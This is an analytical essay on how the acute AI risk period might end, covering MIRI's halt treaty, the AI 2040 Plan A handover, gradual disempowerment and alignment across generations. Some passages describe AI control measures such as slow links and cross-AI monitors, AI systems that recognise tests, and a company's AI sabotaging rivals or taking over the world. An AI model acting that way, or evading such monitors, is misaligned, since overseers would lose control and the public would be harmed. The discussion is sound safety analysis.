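Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in his own name, considers this one of the biggest uncertainties about an international halt. Using the same study's halving time of about eight months, he estimates that if everyone else paused, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's abilities in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to be slower during a pause, because fewer people would be working on it with fewer chips, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

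He also doubts that one great power could check that another had no secret research programme. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned them. Surveillance strict enough to rule this out for AI would itself be frightening. He guesses that a large coalition could rely on controls over computing power for at least a few years and perhaps much longer, but that a pause that has to last for decades may fail because research is so hard to police.

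That is a serious problem for MIRI, whose plan may need decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want to use the time to make some people more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it works by altering biological brains. He would instead have closely supervised AI systems do alignment research during the halt, which could be much faster. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to do the work might not be aligned. This disagreement about what could end a halt is part of why the two sides differ on how long one can last.

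### Approving the next step

Carlsmith thinks a plan for restraint needs a way to approve further development as well as a way to stop it. He would prefer rules that apply again at each new level of ability, with a standard that developers can realistically meet, and he does not expect researchers to solve alignment once and for all. Under such rules, each approval would cover only the next step, so no single announcement would end the acute risk period.

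Within one country, a company can show a regulator why its next model is safe, and the regulator can keep the company's methods secret from its competitors. Rival powers may have no neutral party to fill this role. If the United States had to prove to an international body that its next model was safe, it would assume that China would learn how the model worked. Leaked secrets could then speed up any hidden project and shorten how long the pause could last.

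The draft treaty has this problem in a strong form, because its technical body must pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. That is tolerable during the halt, when nobody is supposed to be developing new methods, but once development resumed, the same rule would give each government the other's best methods. The single monitored project that Scher and colleagues suggest would avoid this, since the two countries would share one set of secrets. But it would also put the world's most powerful technology under one organization, and Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power in this way.

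He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, and thinks people who work on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that this is a real drawback. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead. On tyranny, they reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. That is a good argument for stopping a race between companies, but it doesn't show that two governments with a permanent right to inspect and bomb data centres would give up their powers when the time came.

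### The cost of waiting

Bostrom objects to the length of the halt. In his models, superintelligence would extend people's lives, so each year of delay loses some of that benefit. He calculates the best delay for many combinations of initial risk and rate of safety progress, and finds that it is usually less than ten years. The best delay is short when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little, unless the risk is extreme. It is longest when the rate of progress is between these extremes.

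Bostrom would also pause at a different point, after AGI is built but before it is deployed. In a later version of the model, safety research is fairly slow until AGI exists, then speeds up for some weeks or months because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. Progress stays fast for about another year and then tails off. The best plan in this model is often to reach AGI quickly, then wait months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom adds that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

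Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, they argue, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who can train one. Bostrom's burst of safety progress can happen only if developers can keep an AGI confined while they study it and nobody steals it. Someone who doubts either condition will find his timing reckless, however much they value the lives at stake.

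Bostrom also models a decision-maker who tests the system while waiting. Each test detects the danger with a probability equal to the system's actual risk of killing everyone, so a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish these two, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to end a halt based on test results.

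Carlsmith agrees with weighing delay against risk but cares more about future generations. He assumes a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and a 0.75% annual chance of death for the average person. On those figures, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks waiting could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

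Carlsmith's exit condition is very different from MIRI's. Suppose that building superintelligence now would carry a 20% risk, and that research lowers the risk by two percentage points a year for five years and by 0.05 points a year after that. Carlsmith's reasoning would favour ending the halt after five years, with a 10% risk remaining, because the other dangers would by then be growing faster than the danger from AI was shrinking. MIRI's conditions would keep the halt in place. Even if ending the halt were right, the world would still face the remaining risk from AI.

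### Steps towards an agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote, when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China about superintelligence and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The dialogue does not oblige either government to reduce training, but it and the channel fit the six-stage path that the MIRI researchers sketch in an appendix, which begins with joint declarations and secure communication. The two powers would then tell each other about large training runs in advance, and would negotiate limits on training only in the third stage.

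The treaty may also need redrafting before anyone signs it. Scher and colleagues assumed that running the AI systems of August 2025 could do little to advance superintelligence, so they concentrated on preventing new training. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research makes sense only if running the model could speed up that research. Scher and colleagues also warned that controlling what existing models do would require more invasive inspections and might become impossible.

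## The AI 2040 plan: a slowdown that ends with a handover to trusted AI

MIRI's draft treaty would let two governments end a halt whenever both wanted to. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland belongs to, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan whose last step is the end of the slowdown. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The group became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a grim forecast of a race to superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers now hold that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

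The AI Futures Project wrote the plan as a year-by-year story in which the US government makes only good decisions and every other government acts as the group thinks it really would. *AI 2040*, the post that announced the plan, describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and as the "least bad plan we currently know of". Superintelligence arrives in the story in 2040. The group chose 2030 as the date it would have arrived if the American and Chinese governments had done nothing.

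### From a deal in 2029 to a handover in 2040

*What Is AI 2040?*, a business column by the consultant Ryuta Hamamoto (2026), retells the scenario. The column was produced with help from AI and then checked by a person against the sources. In his account, the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Companies declare their large purchases of AI chips, each government sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and nobody trains new models until the inspections work. Development resumes in 2030 under a group of countries called the Consortium. By 2035 the best AI systems match top human experts in every field. Developers then stop making them more capable and spend the next five years trying to align them.

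Under the deal, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect, so neither would have to trust the other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto points out a slightly different figure in the scenario itself, where each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The devices for monitoring the data centres don't exist yet, and Alexander expects them to take one or two years to develop.

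The companies that now build AI would keep building it, but the two governments would set a limit on its capabilities and raise that limit together. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he wants to require frontier training centres to publish their models' architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Outsiders could then spot a dangerous method before anyone used it widely.

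The AI 2040 plan stops at the level of top human experts because its authors think people can control such systems without trusting them. Alexander describes data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and where guards search everyone who enters or leaves. AI systems from other companies and countries watch each system and report anything suspicious to humans, who also read the watched system's written reasoning. He doesn't think these precautions would contain a superintelligence.

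The confined systems would then do tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment research. Around 2040, once people were very certain that the systems were fully aligned, they would hand the systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders would still decide everyday policy. But an AI system would control the nuclear missiles, and it would refuse if a leader attempted a coup or tried to launch them for no reason.

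### Why the authors think a slowdown has to end

Their main reason is that agreements between rivals don't last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, by Alexander's count. Lifland guesses, with a wide margin of error, that a deal to slow or stop AI has a 35% to 40% chance of collapsing or losing much of its force within five years, or 8% to 10% a year. If the risk stayed that high, a deal would have about a 1% chance of lasting 50 years with most of its force intact.

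Hidden chips set a second limit. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that if China concealed 1.5% of its computing power and used it to train the most dangerous military AI it could, the project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group worries more about the deal itself. It estimates a chance of about 10% that a secret project reaches top-expert AI undetected before 2040, and about 50% that the deal fails or badly weakens by then, according to a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of the debate.

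The third reason, which also undermines MIRI's computation thresholds, is that a dangerous system takes less equipment to train as technology improves. Alexander thinks that preventing this completely could require authoritarian measures. Like Carlsmith, he also counts the other dangers that build up during a delay, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

These are good reasons to expect a slowdown to end, but none of them is evidence that AI has become safe. The treaty may fail before the research succeeds, so the plan could reach its deadline without meeting its exit condition. On AI 2040's own figures, this is about as likely as not.

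### What happens if the deal breaks down early

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the group Forethought, thinks that a breakdown could leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down. His worry is about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software speeds up the next improvement, and ability rises very fast. Plan A holds back software just before that point but lets companies go on building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with flammable buildings. The authors estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which gives:

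| If the deal breaks down in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | 1 year |
| 2033 | about 100× | about 25× | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000× | about 600× | less than a day |

The danger also grows because more companies and countries would have enough chips, and because developers would have published powerful methods that the Consortium had banned. Anyone who broke the deal could start using them at once. A government that feared this might break the deal first.

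How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without the deal. If an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. If a chip shortage would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan would create a new danger.

AI 2040 answers the objection, which Davidson raised on a draft, with "mutually assured compute destruction". China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily destroy them. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they received regular encrypted messages from the other country. If either side cheated, it would lose its chips. The plan favours progress through bigger data centres over better algorithms because governments can switch off a data centre, but nobody can recall a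 leaked algorithm. Larsen accepts that the building programme is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern and both the inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable.

Davidson doubts that the threat is reliable. The victim would have to detect cheating and be willing to strike within days, before the cheat finished its intelligence explosion or copied its models elsewhere. Under nuclear deterrence, each country refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. By the same reasoning, China would leave American data centres alone, because the US would destroy China's in return. To stop a cheat from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A new president might be less willing to carry out the threat, and a government that deliberated for a few days might act too late.

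This is the most serious objection to the plan. If the stock of chips keeps growing, Davidson's possible fix is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres, without asking a human, when they detect a violation. That would let AI decide to use military force in the 2030s, while the plan still keeps AI in guarded buildings because nobody is sure it can be trusted.

Davidson would rather start the other way round, by limiting chips and letting abilities rise slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built. But efficient software may make a system's reasoning harder for humans to read, and secret projects can steal software more easily than chips. He isn't sure which approach is safer and has the impression that the authors aren't either.

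### Plan S, the longer halt

AI 2040 also describes a full shutdown, called Plan S. Governments would stop all frontier development, with no plan to resume until they had taken several years to think. This resembles the halt that MIRI wants. Hamamoto reports that its authors are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might even be better than Plan A. They would prefer it if they expected the deal to be stable, and if more capable AI would do little for safety research or would bring more danger than help. They also grant that a simple ban would be harder for regulators to botch than a rule requiring them to judge each new system.

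AI 2040 recommends Plan A on the expectation that even a well-run shutdown (Plan S) would collapse within about a decade. Lifland compares the two plans in a case where the deal breaks down after three years. By then, better AI systems would have done a lot of alignment research under Plan A, while people working under Plan S would have had much less help from AI.

Some critics reject the assumption that AI would help much with alignment research. One thinks that current AI systems and their likely successors aren't good at the kind of insight whose absence holds the research back. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?* finds handing over to AI in barely more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and wants to use the growing political support for a slowdown to win a full halt. The reply was that no deal against all AI progress can last for thousands of years, so the world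 would eventually face the same choice again.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asked why Plan S left out making people more intelligent, which Yudkowsky and Soares see as the purpose of a long pause. One of the authors answered that more intelligent people might build superintelligence faster. He also thought that making the whole population more intelligent would take at least 30 years, and very probably more than 60, which is longer than he or his colleagues expect any deal to hold.

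Even Lifland's version of Plan S would end in superintelligence. If the deal were very stable, he would wait perhaps 30 to 100 years and then build it, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects would remain dangerous in the meantime. So his dispute with supporters of a longer halt is partly about whether a handover to AI is ever acceptable.

### Why haste matters less after the handover

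Deals break down, states cheat and nuclear wars start because people make bad decisions. Alexander argues that if trustworthy AI systems have the final say over weapons and enforcement, nobody can start a war or a secret race, and the reasons for hurrying disappear.

The AI systems would still have to decide when to build superintelligence, and that takes more knowledge than keeping missiles safe. An alignment method can work for a system as capable as the best humans and fail for one far beyond them. In the scenario, an intelligence explosion begins soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. If the systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would let them wait, since medicine would probably have cured ageing by then.

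The handover is therefore similar to MIRI's stable period, except that AI systems, rather than a halt, keep the world safe. It would end the part of the acute risk period that comes from human rivalry, but superintelligence would still be to come. The plan leaves the AI systems to solve the separate problem of aligning each new generation of AI.

### Exit plans for a single company

Most plans for the end of the dangerous period cover the whole world, but several researchers have written plans for one careful developer. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, divides the work into three periods: before AI can do any job that a person can do remotely, when it first can, and afterwards. He gives no tasks for the last period. He hopes the company will have made its most important decisions by then, and expects AI systems to do the remaining safety research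 better than people could.

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) considers three outcomes that such a company might aim for: building trustworthy AI systems that replace its human safety researchers, helping to bring about a long coordinated pause, or destroying itself as a competitor. Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) is more modest. It discusses waystations, which are intermediate goals that would leave people better placed to solve the rest of the problem, such as a global pause, automated alignment researchers, and humans with enhanced abilities.

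None of these would mark the end of the acute risk period for the whole world. Bowman's list ends when one company has done its part, a company that destroys itself leaves its rivals racing, and a waystation is by definition an intermediate stage. They do show what a developer could do if no government acted.

A supplement to AI 2040 by Greenblatt and Larsen describes this plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. They call it a very rough draft. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that the company would make its systems more capable until they could automate both AI research and safety work. It would then stop increasing their abilities, use most of its lead to make them trustworthy, and hand over to them. After that, the systems would do nearly all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions.

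The systems would then have to deal with the company's rivals. Greenblatt and Larsen sketch four ways:

- They could find an alignment method so cheap that every competitor adopts it.
- They could outrun the competitors.
- They could help to bring in regulation that stops the competitors or forces them to use safe methods.
- They could sabotage the competitors, or even take over the world.

The last of these is a pivotal act by the AI for its makers, which again raises the question of who would be in charge afterwards. The authors think AI takeover is arguably the most likely result of this plan, because a lead of a few months adds so little safety. If a handover looked too dangerous, the company could let its rivals overtake it and share its safety research with them, or try to build working simulations of human brains that could keep up with AI. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that companies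 would be willing to do either.

### What would show that the systems can be trusted

The first trusted systems must be in what Greenblatt calls a "basin of good deference", meaning that they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure that the systems they create are more so. This describes the goal, but whether the systems meet it depends on what they do later, so no one can observe it directly on the day of the handover.

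An author replied to a critic on the Alignment Forum's page for *AI 2040* that the story relies mainly on a very long time with AI at roughly human level, during which many people can use and study it. Years of good behaviour under guard would be some evidence that an AI can be trusted. But a system that cannot escape has little to gain from misbehaving, so its behaviour in a guarded data centre is weak evidence of how it would behave with nuclear weapons. The same author agreed that making AI philosophically competent may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. This matters because systems with the final say would have to judge questions that have no agreed answer.

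In Alexander's best case, the researchers replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it accepts correction. That would be better evidence than a record of good behaviour, but nobody knows whether it is possible. Without a proof, the condition is to be "very certain", and he doesn't say how certain that is.

The deal's fragility would make it hard to insist on a strict standard for the handover. Lifland attributes about half of his estimated risk to the deal collapsing outright, which comes to roughly a 4% chance of collapse each year. He puts the chance of an AI takeover in an all-out race at 75%. If a race that followed a collapse were just as dangerous, each year of waiting would add about 3 percentage points of takeover risk. A government that accepted these figures should hand over as soon as another year of research would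 lower the risk of handing over by less than that, even if it still saw a 15% chance that the systems were untrustworthy. Carlsmith reasons the same way about when to end a halt, and in both cases the danger would not be over when the decision was made.

AI 2040 doesn't claim that its plan would make the world safe. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimate that a serious attempt at Plan A from 2029 would have a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 25% and 10% for an all-out race. Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact numbers but confident that Plan A beats the alternatives that don't involve a shutdown. The five authors who gave estimates put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A at between 3% and 15%.

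### Who decides, and whether anyone could undo it

In the scenario, regulators gradually relax the rules, and AI systems come to run more and more institutions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal has no decision procedures. This is a serious gap at the end of the plan, when somebody has to declare that the systems are aligned. The leaders with the power to approve the handover would lose the final say over their own weapons, and each would have to believe that the other side's AI would also refuse to attack.

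The systems also have to be aligned with someone's values. Alexander expects each country to give its AI its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. He expects the systems to then settle their differences by bargaining in ways humans can't follow. A government that disliked the result would have little reason to call the process transparent, however much the developers had published.

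Companies may also no longer be involved by then. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government that really believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies. If so, very few people would control the decision, and the plan would be much less likely to reach its goal of sharing the technology among dozens of companies in many countries.

Reversibility is one of the plan's four principles, and until 2040 governments could still destroy the data centres. The handover removes that option because, as Hamamoto describes the ending, AI comes to run so much that humans could no longer shut it all down. This is the least reversible step in the plan, and it comes when people would most want to correct a mistake. Aligned systems might well agree to be shut down, but people would discover any misalignment too late to shut the systems down themselves.

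Mowshowitz notes that Ngo, who helped improve the plan, and its authors would all prefer a slower handover than the one in the story. Handing over one responsibility at a time would let people take back the early ones if something went wrong. Greenblatt and Larsen see a danger in a gradual handover, at least for a company in a race, because responsibilities can shift to AI without anyone deciding that they should. They expect developers to keep believing they are in charge after events have become too fast for them to follow. They would prefer that people hand over deliberately on a particular date, after measuring whether the systems are ready.

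## Gradual disempowerment: the case that there is no finish line

Greenblatt and Larsen worry that a company's responsibilities could shift to AI without anyone deciding that they should. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think the same thing could happen to whole societies. Businesses, voters and officials would hand over one task after another because AI did each one better or more cheaply. No AI system would have to revolt. Eventually people would be unable to change what their economies and governments did, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

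The definition of the acute risk period doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, because it concerns catastrophes that some actor could cause, and no single actor causes this one. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI models. Governments could enforce it perfectly and truthfully announce that nobody could destroy the world with AI, while those models took over more and more of the work in offices and ministries.

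### How people could lose influence without a revolt

The argument is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, though far from perfectly, for two reasons. People deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems need human workers, soldiers, officials and audiences. If AI does the work, that need disappears. Deliberate influence weakens too, because a government that doesn't need its citizens has less reason to heed their votes. AI may also follow bad incentives, such as the profit in keeping users hooked on an app, more efficiently than people do. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others. If they all drift away from serving people, people may end up with no say over resources or events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

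A general strike can bring down a government today because people do nearly all the work. If AI did 95% of it, ministers could wait for the strikers to give up. Customers would still have some influence, but most people buy things with their wages, and wages fall when AI does the same job for less.

The change may not show in employment figures at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, predicts that human workers will face competition from teams of people and AI before they face AI systems that work alone. If the people in such a team let the assistant's values shape the work, and the team still wins because it is faster, important work could drift away from what people want while people still have the jobs.

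*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, compares governments funded by AI companies to those funded by oil. A government that gets its money from oil instead of workers has little incentive to look after its population, and the same would be true if the money came from AI companies. The paper adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two states give their citizens generous benefits but little political power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway found oil and remained a democracy, but Norwegians still do most of the country's work.

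Culture is the least obvious of the three. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* credits Kulveit and colleagues with the point that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. A society whose customs stopped its members from working would have collapsed. Once AI did the work, a custom or ideology could spread even if it ruined the people who held it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins with culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it cites social media algorithms, which it says radicalised politics and shifted elections within a decade. Researchers still dispute how much of that the algorithms caused, so the precedent is weaker than the paper suggests.

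If one of the three systems stops serving people, another seems able to correct it. An economist may expect the state to tax AI companies and share out the money, while a political scientist may rely on a healthy culture to keep the state honest. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* compares this to a shell game, in which the ball is always under another cup. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three systems would be losing their need for people at the same time, and each correction would put more strain on the system making it. Giving everyone shares in AI companies has the same weakness. Dividends could replace wages for as long as courts and governments protected small shareholders, but those institutions would no longer depend on these people.

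Aligning each AI system with its user would not prevent any of this. A company's aligned AI would help the company replace its staff. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats the loss of control as the baseline outcome even if developers solve alignment in this sense, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. Some people use "aligned" in a much stronger sense, to mean serving what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. A system aligned in that sense might refuse to take part, or at least warn people. So part of the disagreement about whether alignment would be enough is about what the word means.

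### Why no date is safe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. The paper represents influence as a number between 0 and 1. That number describes a single day, so it doesn't show whether people could recover from a low value. Even a high value could fall over the next decade, because businesses and governments will have a reason to replace people for as long as AI keeps getting better and cheaper.

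Someone who launches a superintelligence will presumably learn whether it was safe, but gradual disempowerment has no comparable event that would show the danger had passed. At most, a government could say that people can still reverse what they have handed over to AI, and it would have to keep checking. For example, it might run a tax office or a hospital for a week without AI. A failure would be a useful warning, but a success would be reassuring only until the institution delegated something else.

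There may be a deadline for acting, though. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. If that is right, the chance to protect people could disappear unnoticed while the pressure against them continued.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) doubts that societies would lose control so smoothly, because the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out strikes, mass movements, countries that choose differently, and people who change their minds. People also react to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", long before AI was able to take control.

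He offers mechanisms and historical parallels but no probabilities. They make a steady decline less likely, but they don't establish a point at which the risk ends, since a movement can win in one decade and still lose in the next. Strikes and votes work best while governments still need people, so resistance may fail if it comes too late.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also see no finish line, but their reason is that they see no decisive period to get through. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that its abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they focus on how much power people give it. They expect that to change slowly, because companies have to turn inventions into products and then reorganise around them. Factories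 had electric power for decades before it did much for their productivity, since owners first had to redesign the buildings. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI is more likely to do a gradually rising share of AI research than to suddenly start improving itself.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take gradual harms seriously, including inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They think these harms matter more than catastrophes if AI is a normal technology, but consider them "unlikely to be existential" because they expect people to stay in charge. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

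Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues here. If AI became more reliable than the person checking it, businesses would save money by removing the person. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that this has happened in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few important tasks are like chess. They expect AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. They give little weight to experiments in which people only change an opinion or give a small bonus to charity, because people often donate anyway. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that effects can arrive gradually without the technology being normal. That seems right, because AI could spread as slowly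 as electricity and still, unlike electricity, replace the judgement of the people who run things.

Their remedy is resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. It includes early-warning systems, better computer security, whistleblower protection and a strong press, all of which require work that has no end point.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that emergency controls on AI would not end either. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, they say that rivals can match the best models within months and that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, would answer that AI chips are such a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments didn't have to rebuild the nuclear nonproliferation system every few years, but would face the same demand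 for restrictions with each new digital technology. The result, they write, would be "a permanent expansion of government powers". But in one of their own historical examples, court rulings and executive decisions reversed US restrictions on exporting encryption software. They also concede that governments have done little to build resilience so far.

Resilience depends on a society surviving a disaster and learning from it, so it offers less protection against a disaster that nobody survives. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk that may turn out to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact. On this view, concern about misaligned AI could end the same way, with researchers discovering that the danger had never existed. But AI keeps changing,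 unlike the asteroid's orbit, so a reassuring discovery about today's systems might not apply to their successors. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission in an argument about catastrophe.

### A new alignment problem with every generation

An alignment method that works on one AI system may fail on a more capable one. The new system may recognise when its developers are testing it, or reason in ways they can't follow. So as long as people build more capable systems, they will need new evidence that each new one is safe.

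Ord's arithmetic for annual risk also applies to successive generations of AI. If each generation has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that 100 generations pass without a catastrophe is about 37%. If the chance starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total risk stays below 2% however many generations follow.

The time between AI generations can shrink. At one generation a year, 100 generations take a century. If AI did most of the research and a new generation arrived every month, 100 generations would take a little over eight years, and a 1% risk from each would amount to about 11% a year.

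Ten generations of AI without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is falling, because that record is almost as likely if the risk is constant. If each generation carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that the first ten cause none. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the chance is 98%. A government that wanted to declare the danger over would need to understand why each generation was safer than the last.

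### A peak, then a decline

People who expect a decline usually point to the "safety tax", the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe. The tax is small for weak systems because people can see and correct their mistakes. It may be highest for systems around or somewhat above the level of top human experts, which could do enormous damage before anyone has trustworthy AI to help check them. Beyond that point, trusted systems could do most of the safety work, and the tax might fall again.

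The danger depends on whether developers will accept the safety tax, meaning the extra money and time needed to make a system safe. If safety adds a fifth to the cost of a system, most companies might pay. If it adds a year, a company three months ahead of its rivals would lose its lead by waiting. Governments would then need an agreement only while the tax was too high. The acute risk period would end when even the least careful developer was willing to accept the tax and that willingness could be relied on to last. This exit condition is attractive because AI could keep improving after it was met.

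AI systems that make safety work easier also speed up capabilities work, so the safety tax need not fall. A new kind of AI could also make much of what is known about safety useless and push the tax back up. Developers who saw the tax fall for two generations of models could not be sure it had peaked.

People would not be safe immediately after the risk peaks. Suppose the risk is 1% for the first generation, then 2%, 4% and 8%, and that it halves with each generation after that. The total risk is about 21%. Just after the worst generation, the combined risk from all later generations is still about 8%, the same as the risk from the worst one. It takes seven more generations for the remaining risk to fall below 0.1%.

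### Aligned AIs that align their successors

Most plans for a handover, including the one in AI 2040, rest on the hope that people need to align AI only once. If the first trusted systems share people's goals, they will try to make sure their successors do too, and they will be better at this than people are. The risk would then fall with each generation, and the handover would be the finish line.

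But each system could also pass on its mistakes. On a personal blog, engineering87 (2026), in *When AI Builds Itself*, calls the loop in which AI builds better AI "a channel for error" and finds this more worrying than its speed. The post offers no measurement of how fast errors would build up, and much depends on that. As a simple model, let each generation add one unit of new error to whatever it has inherited:

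| What each generation does with the inherited error | Error after 2 generations | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes half of it | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Passes it on unchanged | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Enlarges it by a tenth | 2.1 | 16 | about 138,000 |

In the first case the error levels off, and people could reasonably call the alignment problem finished. This is roughly what Greenblatt means by a "basin of good deference". In the other two cases the error keeps growing, even though the first system was nearly right. The three cases look much the same after the second generation, and by the tenth generation the systems may already be running most things.

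Which case applies depends on whether a system can recognise its own errors. An arithmetic mistake is easy to find because the correct answer doesn't depend on who checks it. But a system with slightly distorted goals would judge its successor by those goals and find nothing wrong. Correcting the distortion requires a standard from outside the chain of systems. Developers could keep an exact copy of an early trusted system and ask it to review what later ones propose, but it might not understand the proposals. A written statement of goals would last, but the later systems would interpret it. Human reviewers could object only while they could follow the reasoning, which is probably not very long.

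Aligned AIs might reliably align their successors, but nobody has shown that they would. Developers could test part of the claim before any handover by planting a small flaw in the goals of a confined system, letting it train a successor, and checking whether the flaw shrank. Repeating the test over many generations would make it more informative, but it would be much less informative if the systems behaved differently outside confinement.

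### Problems that alignment would leave open

Even if every generation did exactly what its developers wanted, other problems would remain. Some writers call these "post-alignment problems", although several of them would be easier to deal with before anyone builds superintelligence. They differ in whether they could end:

| Problem | Acute or permanent |
|---|---|
| Terrorists or a malevolent ruler use AI to do harm | Acute until somebody can reliably prevent it, after which the prevention has to last |
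| Powerful AI systems fight or threaten each other, perhaps by creating suffering on a vast scale | Acute while rival systems can do this, and permanent if they settle into such a conflict |
| People gradually lose influence | Permanent pressure, with a possible point of no return |
| Most people can no longer find paid work | Probably permanent, though not an existential catastrophe by itself |
| People mistreat animals, or AI systems that can suffer | Permanent, because new kinds of AI raise the question again |
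| Humanity builds a lasting order on mistaken moral beliefs | Acute until the order becomes impossible to change, and permanent afterwards |

The last problem would be acute in an unusual way, because a new technology could make a moral mistake permanent. People have made moral mistakes throughout history and have later corrected some of them. They would have to avoid a permanent one before anyone uses the technology to lock in the world's values.

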